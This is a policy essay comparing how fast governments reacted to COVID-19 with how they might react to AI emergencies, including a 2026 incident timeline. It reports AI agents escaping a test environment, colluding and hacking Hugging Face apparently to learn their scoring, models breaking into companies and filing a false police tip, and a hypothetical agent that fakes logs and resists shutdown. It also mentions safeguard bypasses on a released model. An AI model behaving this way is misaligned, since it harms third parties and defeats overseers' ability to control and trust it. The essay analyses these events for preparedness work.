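*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) compares each OECD country's daily score on a stringency index from January 2020 to March 2022 with the measures its neighbours had taken in the preceding days. Governments tended to tighten their rules after their neighbours did, but there was no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. The researchers conclude that governments may have kept some restrictions for too long.

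In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the free-market think tank IREF, one of the three researchers reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in neighbours' strictness had about twice the effect of an equivalent rise in a country's own deaths per head. Governments also followed the countries closest to them rather than those that had contained the virus best, which suggests imitation more than learning.

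According to the article, reopening did not spread because emergency committees and prominent experts had an interest in keeping restrictions, people overestimated the risks of lifting them, and leaders who had defended strict rules feared looking inconsistent. These reasons are plausible, but the article gives no figures for any of them, and it also argues that governments intervened too much.

Part of the difference may simply reflect how fast cases rose and fell. Arnold and colleagues found that cases in England grew much faster before the lockdown than they shrank during it. If other countries followed a similar pattern, governments had to tighten within days of one another but could reopen at any point over several weeks. Reopening dates would then be more scattered even if governments watched their neighbours as closely as they had when tightening.

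Still, the asymmetry is some evidence that a shared epidemic doesn't explain everything. If neighbours' decisions coincided only because their infections rose and fell together, those decisions should also be somewhat linked when infections fall.

Curini and colleagues found that countries with weaker institutions copied more, while Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies did. In the OECD these are often opposite groups of countries. The studies cover different periods, which may explain the conflict. In March 2020 no government knew much about the virus, and cautious democracies had most reason to look abroad for support. Over the next two years, well-run governments gathered better data of their own. IREF's article gives the example of Switzerland, which opened its ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21 because it trusted itself to handle a rise in infections, while Italy kept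 its resorts closed. The two studies also measure different things. Curini and colleagues examined how strict the rules were over two years, most of which has no bearing on how fast governments first reacted.

### Who moves first

Copying can speed up a government only after another government has acted. In Sebhatu and colleagues' main model, a country with no earlier adopters in its region gets no boost from copying (1.32⁰ = 1).

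The same problem appears in the simulation by Oswald and colleagues. Their model contains 164 countries, each of which tends to lock down once enough countries with similar income, levels of democracy and location have done so. It leaves out infection numbers and still reproduces the March wave of lockdowns fairly well. But the simulation had to start with the countries that had actually locked down by 1 March, and the model doesn't explain why those countries went first. The good fit is also weak evidence that copying caused the wave, since a model of governments reacting separately to a spreading virus could produce a similar curve.

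According to Cronert's dates, China, Hong Kong, Mongolia, Taiwan and Vietnam were the first to close schools, between 27 January and 3 February. All were close to the outbreak, and all except Mongolia had SARS deaths in 2003, so proximity and experience explain these closures better than copying does. No other government closed schools until Italy did on 24 February, three weeks later. Perhaps governments elsewhere did not copy the early closures in Asia because they did not think their own situation was comparable.

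Governments do not always copy their neighbours either. Finland closed its schools and isolated its capital region, while neighbouring Sweden avoided most such orders. States of emergency spread between neighbours in early 2020, according to Lundgren and colleagues (cited by Oswald and colleagues), but only about half of the world's countries declared one.

A government that copies another's policy also copies the timing, which may not suit its own outbreak. Switzerland and Yemen both first closed schools on 16 March, when Switzerland had 2,200 confirmed cases and Yemen had none. Yemen confirmed its first case 25 days later. It may have had undetected infections, but the two epidemics were almost certainly at very different stages. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that governments following others may have locked down too early, causing social and economic harm sooner than necessary and leaving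 people tired of restrictions when they needed them most.

Copying can also spread delay. If every government waits for a comparable country to act first, none acts, and governments that follow a late leader also act late. In the UK, the devolved governments looked to the UK government to lead and locked down as late as England did.

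## How an AI emergency resembles and differs from a pandemic

An AI emergency is an AI incident whose harm grows within hours to weeks, so governments must decide before the facts are settled, as they had to with COVID-19 in February 2020. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas to monitor, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). But AI emergencies and pandemics are least alike in how much it matters whether one government acts a few days before another, which is the question the COVID-19 studies examined most closely.

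### Incidents, emergencies and slow harms

Most AI incidents are not emergencies. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts as an incident any event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. If a chatbot gave one patient harmful medical advice, that would qualify, but a regulator could spend months on the case without making it worse.

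The OECD ranks events by the harm they do, from incidents through serious incidents to disasters. Zhang and colleagues also classify events by size, reserving "catastrophe" for those that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. But the size of an event does not show how soon a government has to decide. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the meaning of "emergency" used here, because it covers "time-sensitive" threats to national security and bases its approach partly on pandemic planning.

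Slow harms, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, may do more damage in total than any emergency, but a government loses fairly little by taking another month to respond to them. Slow harms can also lead to an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that economies increasingly depend on a few AI providers. If those providers failed at the same time, banking, health care and food distribution could fail with them.

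Nobody has fixed the point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years' experience in humanitarian emergencies, asks who would make that decision internationally. For COVID-19, the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments took little notice.

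### Three examples

In a wave of AI-run cyberattacks, criminals or a hostile state would use AI agents to break into thousands of organisations at once. The agents would do what their users wanted. The nearest precedent is WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom in May 2017. It involved no AI, but infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.

An AI system could also act outside its developer's control without anybody intending harm. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments from them disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices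 nothing because the agent gives it false logs. The original developer cannot switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version.

In the last example, a developer's tests show before release that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. This is not strictly an emergency yet, because nobody has been harmed, but it becomes one if thieves take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if the company plans to release the model the following week. Governments may find this the hardest of the three examples to act on, because they would have to stop a product that has not hurt anyone.

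The table compares these examples with COVID-19. The entries for AI are judgements, since governments have little experience of such emergencies.

| | COVID-19, early 2020 | AI-run cyberattacks | System outside its developer's control | Dangerous capability before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signs | Hospitals and laboratories | Victims and security firms | Developer or operator, if their logs are accurate | Developer's testers |
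| Speed | Doubling about every 3 days in Europe | Hours | Hours to weeks | No growth before release or theft |
| Public count | Daily confirmed cases | Partial and late | None | None |
| Who can stop it | Governments and the public | Software makers, network operators, victims | Developer, cloud provider, data centre | Developer |
| Ready measure | School closures, lockdowns | Software fixes, disconnection | None agreed | Postponing release |
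| Cost of a false alarm | Lost schooling and output | Interrupted services | Interrupted services, perhaps worldwide | Lost sales, a rival's lead |

### First signs and a public count

In January 2020, any government with a laboratory could look for the virus on its own, as Taiwan did among passengers from Wuhan. With AI, companies hold most of the information about how their systems behave and fail, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that governments cannot respond to threats they cannot see. Detection relies mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, with few outside checks. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

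Some laws and codes now set deadlines for developers to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours for safety incidents under a New York law. The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would have had nothing to report for weeks. COVID-19 also spread undetected, through people without symptoms, but the virus could not falsify records, as an AI system might.

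Governments would also lack a number like confirmed cases. That count was badly flawed in 2020, but ministers could compare it with neighbouring countries' counts and watch it double. For an AI emergency, it is not clear what to count. The number of infected computers is a useful measure of a cyberattack, but it means little for a single agent that holds hundreds of stolen passwords. China's guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which would help officials compare events but would not show how fast one was growing. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet, and security reasons to hide flaws they have not yet fixed.

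Without a count, ministers could argue for longer about whether anything serious was happening. Researchers would also lose one of their two measures of response speed, because they could not tell how large the emergency was when each government acted.

### Who can stop it, and with what

Governments could close schools in 2020 because the schools were on their territory and mostly under their authority. In an AI emergency, private firms hold most of the controls. Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. First, the developer monitors the system, cuts its network access or shuts down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can switch off the building's machines. After that, someone has to compel network companies to disconnect the site, and the last resort is to cut its electricity.

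Each step can fail. For example, copies of the model may be running on computers the developer does not control. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the firms refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

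Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI system might deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, a risk with no parallel in an epidemic. Several safeguards could then fail together, and not just by bad luck. Such a system would be far more dangerous than the incidents governments have seen so far, and it is uncertain whether one exists. In ordinary cyberattacks, the concentration of control is often an advantage. WannaCry spread around the world in hours, and one independent researcher stopped it the same evening by registering an internet address, whereas containing COVID-19 required billions of people to change how they lived.

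No measure comparable to closing schools is ready for governments to adopt. The nearest candidate is a "kill switch", a way of shutting an AI system down quickly. US lawmakers have proposed requiring one, while the UK government rejected calls for it in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that blocking a few internet addresses may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once. Officials would first have to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with least disruption and who controls that measure.

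Governments would find it harder to copy each other's policies in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. A government that saw its neighbour close schools during COVID-19 could do the same the next morning. If its neighbour shuts down a data centre in an AI emergency, the government may have no data centre of its own to shut down, or may face a different kind of attack. It also may not need to copy the shutdown, because one country's shutdown could end the problem everywhere.

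### The cost of a false alarm

Closing schools for an epidemic that never came would have deprived pupils of a few weeks of lessons, mostly within one country. The harm from shutting down an AI system by mistake depends on who relies on it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, expects that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that disconnecting one chip harms almost nobody, while disconnecting a whole data centre may harm many. A government that shut down several major providers at once could itself cause the collapse of services that Wilkinson and colleagues fear. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

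A shutdown in an AI emergency can be shorter than a lockdown. Governments had to wait at least nine days to see whether a lockdown was working, but an operator might know within hours whether disconnecting a system had stopped an attack, and could then restore the service. Early action would therefore often be less disruptive than it was in 2020, but only if the measure is narrow and the service can restart safely. During the WannaCry attack, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures, and the attack cost the health service £92 million.

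### When a few days stop mattering

The same arithmetic applies to delay in an AI emergency as in a pandemic. If the number of affected systems doubled every six hours, an eight-day delay would allow 32 doublings and turn one affected system into about 4.3 billion. When COVID-19 cases doubled every three days, the same delay multiplied them by about 6.3. The AI emergency would grow that much in 16 hours.

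No attack would reach 4.3 billion systems, because it would run out of vulnerable ones first. If an attack starts with 100 systems and can reach 200,000, it gets there after 11 doublings, in less than three days. A government that acts on day four then does no better at stopping the spread than one that acts on day twelve.

The six-hour doubling time is an illustration, but it is not extreme. If WannaCry had grown steadily to 200,000 computers in a day, it would have doubled about every 80 minutes starting from one computer, or about every three hours starting from 1,000.

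The reporting deadlines look long for an emergency that doubles every six hours, which would grow 16-fold in 24 hours and about 4,000-fold in 72. In five days, the EU code's limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, it could in theory grow a million-fold. Victims of a cyberattack would probably raise the alarm much sooner, but there might be no such warning if an AI system hid its activity.

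The emergency in Colgan and colleagues' example spreads much more slowly. If the agent went from one organisation to 300 in three weeks, the number doubled about every two and a half days, close to the speed of COVID-19 in Europe. Cronert found that countries with more effective administrations tended to close schools about eight days later. That delay would matter a great deal in Colgan and colleagues' example, as it did in March 2020, but it would make no difference in an emergency that was over in three days.

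How well a government handles the fastest emergencies depends on whether it has decided beforehand who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and whether the operator has a tested way to comply. Chatham House accordingly recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. When a problem is discovered before release, the time available depends on the company's plans, and a government may be able to extend it by asking for a postponement.

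### Do governments learn from warnings?

The best-known attempt to draw lessons for AI from the pandemic, Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), is about AI transforming the economy gradually, over years rather than days. In the definition it uses, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Many people think a slow takeoff would be safer than a sudden change, because institutions could learn from weaker systems, heed warnings and agree in time that there was a problem.

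Krakovna argued that institutions had the same chances with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment and build up testing. As late as March 2020 people still dismissed the disease as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She concluded that, unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Her point about SARS fits Britain better than Taiwan, which did apply what it learned from SARS to set up working border checks.

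Commenters on the post listed several differences:

- Institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough if the important decisions about AI stretched over years.
- Developers can prevent a dangerous AI system from ever being released, whereas nobody can rule out new diseases.
- The causes of AI failures may stay much the same as systems improve, so lessons from weak systems would carry over. The pandemic, by contrast, brought new problems such as worldwide shortages of masks. The commenter who made this point partly withdrew it after others replied that governments had also failed at familiar tasks.
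- The effects of AI on everyday life would be more obvious than a distant outbreak, so people would take it seriously sooner.

Another commenter was more pessimistic than Krakovna and expected AI risk to become a partisan issue. The point about two months is the strongest objection to her argument, but two months would be far too slow for governments in an emergency where harm doubles within hours or days.

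She later noted that Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, but that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. She took the faster reaction as a sign that institutions improve with practice, at least on threats similar to ones they have already faced.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was more pessimistic, arguing in 2022 that a warning event would change little about how governments treat AI. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, governments had come nowhere near a worldwide ban on this research, though only a few scientists had a stake in it. Restraining AI would mean taking on an enormous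 industry over a danger that is harder to explain.

Critics replied that this was one example among many. Governments and companies fixed the "Y2K" date fault in their computers before the year 2000. Governments changed security policy quickly and drastically after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they pay to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. One critic suggested that the outcome depends on factors such as whether decision-makers feel personally threatened, whether the harm comes suddenly and whether a workable option is ready. Soares's defenders answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before.

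The critics' cases show that governments can act on a clear threat, but none required them to restrain a profitable industry. Y2K had a fixed date and a known solution, and asteroid tracking has almost no opponents. Soares's own case is also limited, because it concerns prevention after a disaster rather than the reaction during one. In March 2020 most governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, overriding much larger interests than those of a few virus laboratories. A government could react quickly to an AI emergency and still do little afterwards to prevent another.

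### What four crises led to

Wilkinson and colleagues looked at what followed earlier crises. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, countries signed binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. After the WannaCry cyberattack, Britain centralised its response to such attacks, but little new international governance followed because no institution had the authority or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but also led to few lasting international mechanisms. In the recent Pandemic Agreement, important guidance is missing or non-binding.

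One account attributes the success of the response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions. The harm hit all the major economies alike, institutions already existed to deal with it, experts understood the cause, and a few bodies had the authority to act. Central banks and finance ministries could intervene at once, while the main US banking reform did not become law until July 2010. Most of these conditions were missing during COVID-19. Governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, experts became political targets, and the WHO could not enforce anything.

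The evidence is thin, since Wilkinson and colleagues drew the conditions from a few famous crises and had no other cases to test them on. It also concerns the rules that followed rather than the speed of the first reaction. Still, the conditions plausibly separate the three AI examples. A wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids in many countries would fall to existing cyber agencies with some standing. An AI system that escaped its developer would be more like COVID-19 if the company, its government and rival governments disagreed about what had happened. A dangerous capability found before release would have no victims, and the public might never hear of it.

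## How governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 governments faced a mild version of each of those three examples. In June, US officials decided that a newly released model could help hackers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company. From September, people using AI agents stepped up their attacks on organisations in several countries. None of these incidents did damage on the scale of a pandemic, so the dates show how officials react to warnings rather than to a disaster.

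As with COVID-19, the measured speed of a government's reaction depends on the starting date, so four moments need separate dates. The event is the day the trouble began, and disclosure is the day the public or the authorities learned what caused it. The first formal demand by officials might be a letter asking for documents. The first binding act is an order that forces a company to change what it does. A request for information counts here as a demand, even if a company can be fined for ignoring it, because it leaves the AI system running as before.

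### Two models withdrawn within a day

The fastest reaction of the year concerned a model that nobody has publicly shown to have harmed anyone. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos. Mythos is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations since April. Fable had safeguards against requests that would help an attacker, but researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of them.

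Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe what happened next as almost an accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

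Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily (Politico, as retold in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*). An official told Axios that the administration had talked to the company for hours early on Friday without success. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

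The letter relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials could act the same day in large part because they needed no new legislation. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that remote access to software was not an export, and that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent. One customer sued to overturn the order.

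The decision took about a day counted from Jassy's call, but six to ten weeks counted from April, when officials first had to deal with Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including one that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Amazon's report seems to have triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted.

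It is doubtful that the danger justified the order. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to its findings. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, so her opinion is not fully independent, but the government did not publish its evidence or, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company's attitude and told Axios that pausing access would have avoided the episode.

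Lifting the order took much longer than issuing it. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which leaves unclear what, if anything, had changed in the model. Over the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI agreed without an order.

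### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by giving tens of thousands of AI agents security exercises to solve. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the exercises.

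METR dates the attack from 11 July, while Fortune's (2026) timeline, based on Hugging Face's records, runs from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the attackers out and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents had carried it out.

OpenAI did not either. It had asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI, and it began investigating its own systems on 19 July, according to the timeline Willison retells in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used. It learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach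 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), 12 days after the attack began and eight days after it ended.

An earlier starting point would also be reasonable. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' first unexpected messages to one another to May and an outage they caused to early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Agents had also taken over a dormant German website in the spring and used it as a message board. OpenAI filed a report on that episode with the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). The arrival date matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay"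 (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

Officials in Washington responded with questions, but none of the letters sent to OpenAI could compel it to change anything. On 23 July the FBI declined to comment (Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). On 31 July the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)). They were mainly worried that OpenAI had apparently not noticed the attack while it was happening. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026)) announced a second letter, from a larger group of members, on 10 August. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company, and a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation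 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began investigating at OpenAI on 29 July, two days before the first letter from Congress. They spent six days there and received more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI invited them, set the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions as a result. Much of what the public knows about why the agents acted as they did therefore depends on access that the company could have refused.

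### Europe's questions and California's lawsuit

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). At that point, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to companies informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office gained the power to compel answers on 2 August, a date the law had fixed long before. The Commission had published its rules of procedure on 21 July, by coincidence the day OpenAI came forward, and was adding 38 people to the office (Fortune (2026)). Europe was expanding its powers during the incident, but on a schedule set independently of it.

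*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the European Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the AI Act. By 14 October, the AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Europe's first formal demand came 36 days after disclosure if OpenAI was among the companies that received the August requests, and up to 85 days after disclosure if it was not.

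On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

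California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit could take years, and the court may not order what the state demands.

These delays did less harm than similar delays in March 2020. The attack on Hugging Face was over before anyone outside the two companies knew whose agents had carried it out, so no government order could have shortened it. An early order could only have made a repeat less likely.

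### Claude's break-ins and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests, and it later added a fourth case. Its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, while a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that the targets were real. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt to hide it. The Commission responded as it did to OpenAI, with informal contact by 31 July and formal requests reported 76 days after the disclosure.

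Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed another group of cases on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned that it came from a model only after Anthropic had worked this out. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

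In this case, the authorities' speed hardly matters, because they had nothing to react to for most of the time. The police could not tell the tip from other junk messages. The quickest remedy also came from the company, which suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The autumn attacks

Criminals and others using AI agents caused the closest thing to a spreading epidemic in 2026. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest, and it misses any breach the victim has not noticed. Even so, it is the closest equivalent in these cases to a daily count of confirmed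 infections.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It said the attackers were using familiar methods with more speed and persistence, at lower cost, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*).

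Organisations were free to ignore these warnings, so the benefit of an early warning depends on how many organisations act on it. Warnings were probably still the right kind of measure, since the victims could apply most of the remedies themselves and no single company could stop the attacks.

### The delays side by side

The table gives the dates, followed in brackets by the number of days since the date in the previous column. "None" means none as of 6 December.

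| Case and authority | Event | Disclosure | First formal demand | Binding act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US government | 9 June (release) | 11 June, to officials (2) | 12 June (1) | 12 June (0) |
| Hugging Face, US Congress | 9 July | 21 July (12) | 31 July (10) | None |
| Hugging Face, European Commission | 9 July | 21 July (12) | By 14 October (up to 85) | None |
| Hugging Face, California | 9 July | 21 July (12) | 16 November (118) | None |
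| Claude break-ins, European Commission | Before 30 July | 30 July | By 14 October (up to 76) | None |
| False tip, Philadelphia police | July | 9 October (at least 70) | None known | None |
| Autumn attacks, United Kingdom | September | 24 November (55 to 84) | Advice only | None |
| Autumn attacks, United States | October or earlier | 5 December (at least 35) | Advice only | None |

In June, the US government took a day to act against a model with no known victims. No federal body is known to have issued a binding order over the agents that broke into a company in July. Part of the reason is that the government acted in June through export controls, which restrict who may use a model. Barring foreign customers would have changed little in July, because only OpenAI could use the model that did most of the damage. The June danger also still lay ahead, and one company could remove it by turning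 off two products, whereas the July attack had ended. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

The table covers few cases, and officials' interest probably influenced which ones became well known. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and most of them are not in the table. An average of the table's delays would mean little, partly because it would combine a forced shutdown, a polite letter and a lawsuit. Every developer whose models broke into something in these cases is American, so the table cannot show how Beijing, for example, would treat a Chinese company in the same position.

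Some of the dates make officials look faster or slower than they were. The Commission was talking to both companies before the public knew of their incidents, and California may have questioned OpenAI privately before suing. The table records only steps that became public. The COVID-19 studies similarly record announcements but not the preparation behind them.

### The White House accord

The broadest US response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The companies' commitments are general and voluntary, so it is hard to count the accord as a reaction to any single incident.

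The US government had no public timetable for its main safeguards until 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. It also said that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). If OpenAI meets the December deadline, it will have an outside auditor 163 days after announcing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

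A company that misses these dates breaks a promise but no law, though after June that difference may be smaller. The day after the Fable order, one person familiar with it told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a model because officials asked it to.

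## Which predictors carry over to an AI emergency

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to show what kind of government reacts fast, so any forecast has to draw on evidence from COVID-19. If a factor such as a competent civil service predicted how quickly governments acted in 2020, and the mechanism through which it did so would also operate in an AI emergency, it should predict how quickly governments respond to one.

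A conclusion that depends on three fairly likely premises can still be doubtful. Someone who is 80% sure of the first, 60% sure of the second given the first, and 50% sure of the third given the other two should be only 24% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). The factor might still predict speed for some other reason, so the 24% applies only to this argument.

The second premise is needed because an AI emergency changes the available measures, the people who carry them out and the people who bear the burden. A correlation can be useful without an explanation while circumstances stay the same, but when they change, a forecaster has to know which of them produced the correlation. A government that wants to become faster needs the explanation even more, because changing something that merely accompanied a fast reaction in 2020 would not make it faster.

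The fastest AI emergencies may be over within days, before neighbouring countries' responses or voters' anger can influence ministers. In those emergencies, a factor can matter only if it shaped what the government did beforehand.

### Would able states wait again?

In 2020, better-run governments mostly closed their schools later but started testing and tracing sooner. The most likely explanation is that they had narrower measures to try first. Better-run governments would also have narrower measures in an AI emergency, such as testing a model themselves, asking its developer to restrict it, or sending technicians to a hospital under attack. In June, US officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its models before ordering it to do so.

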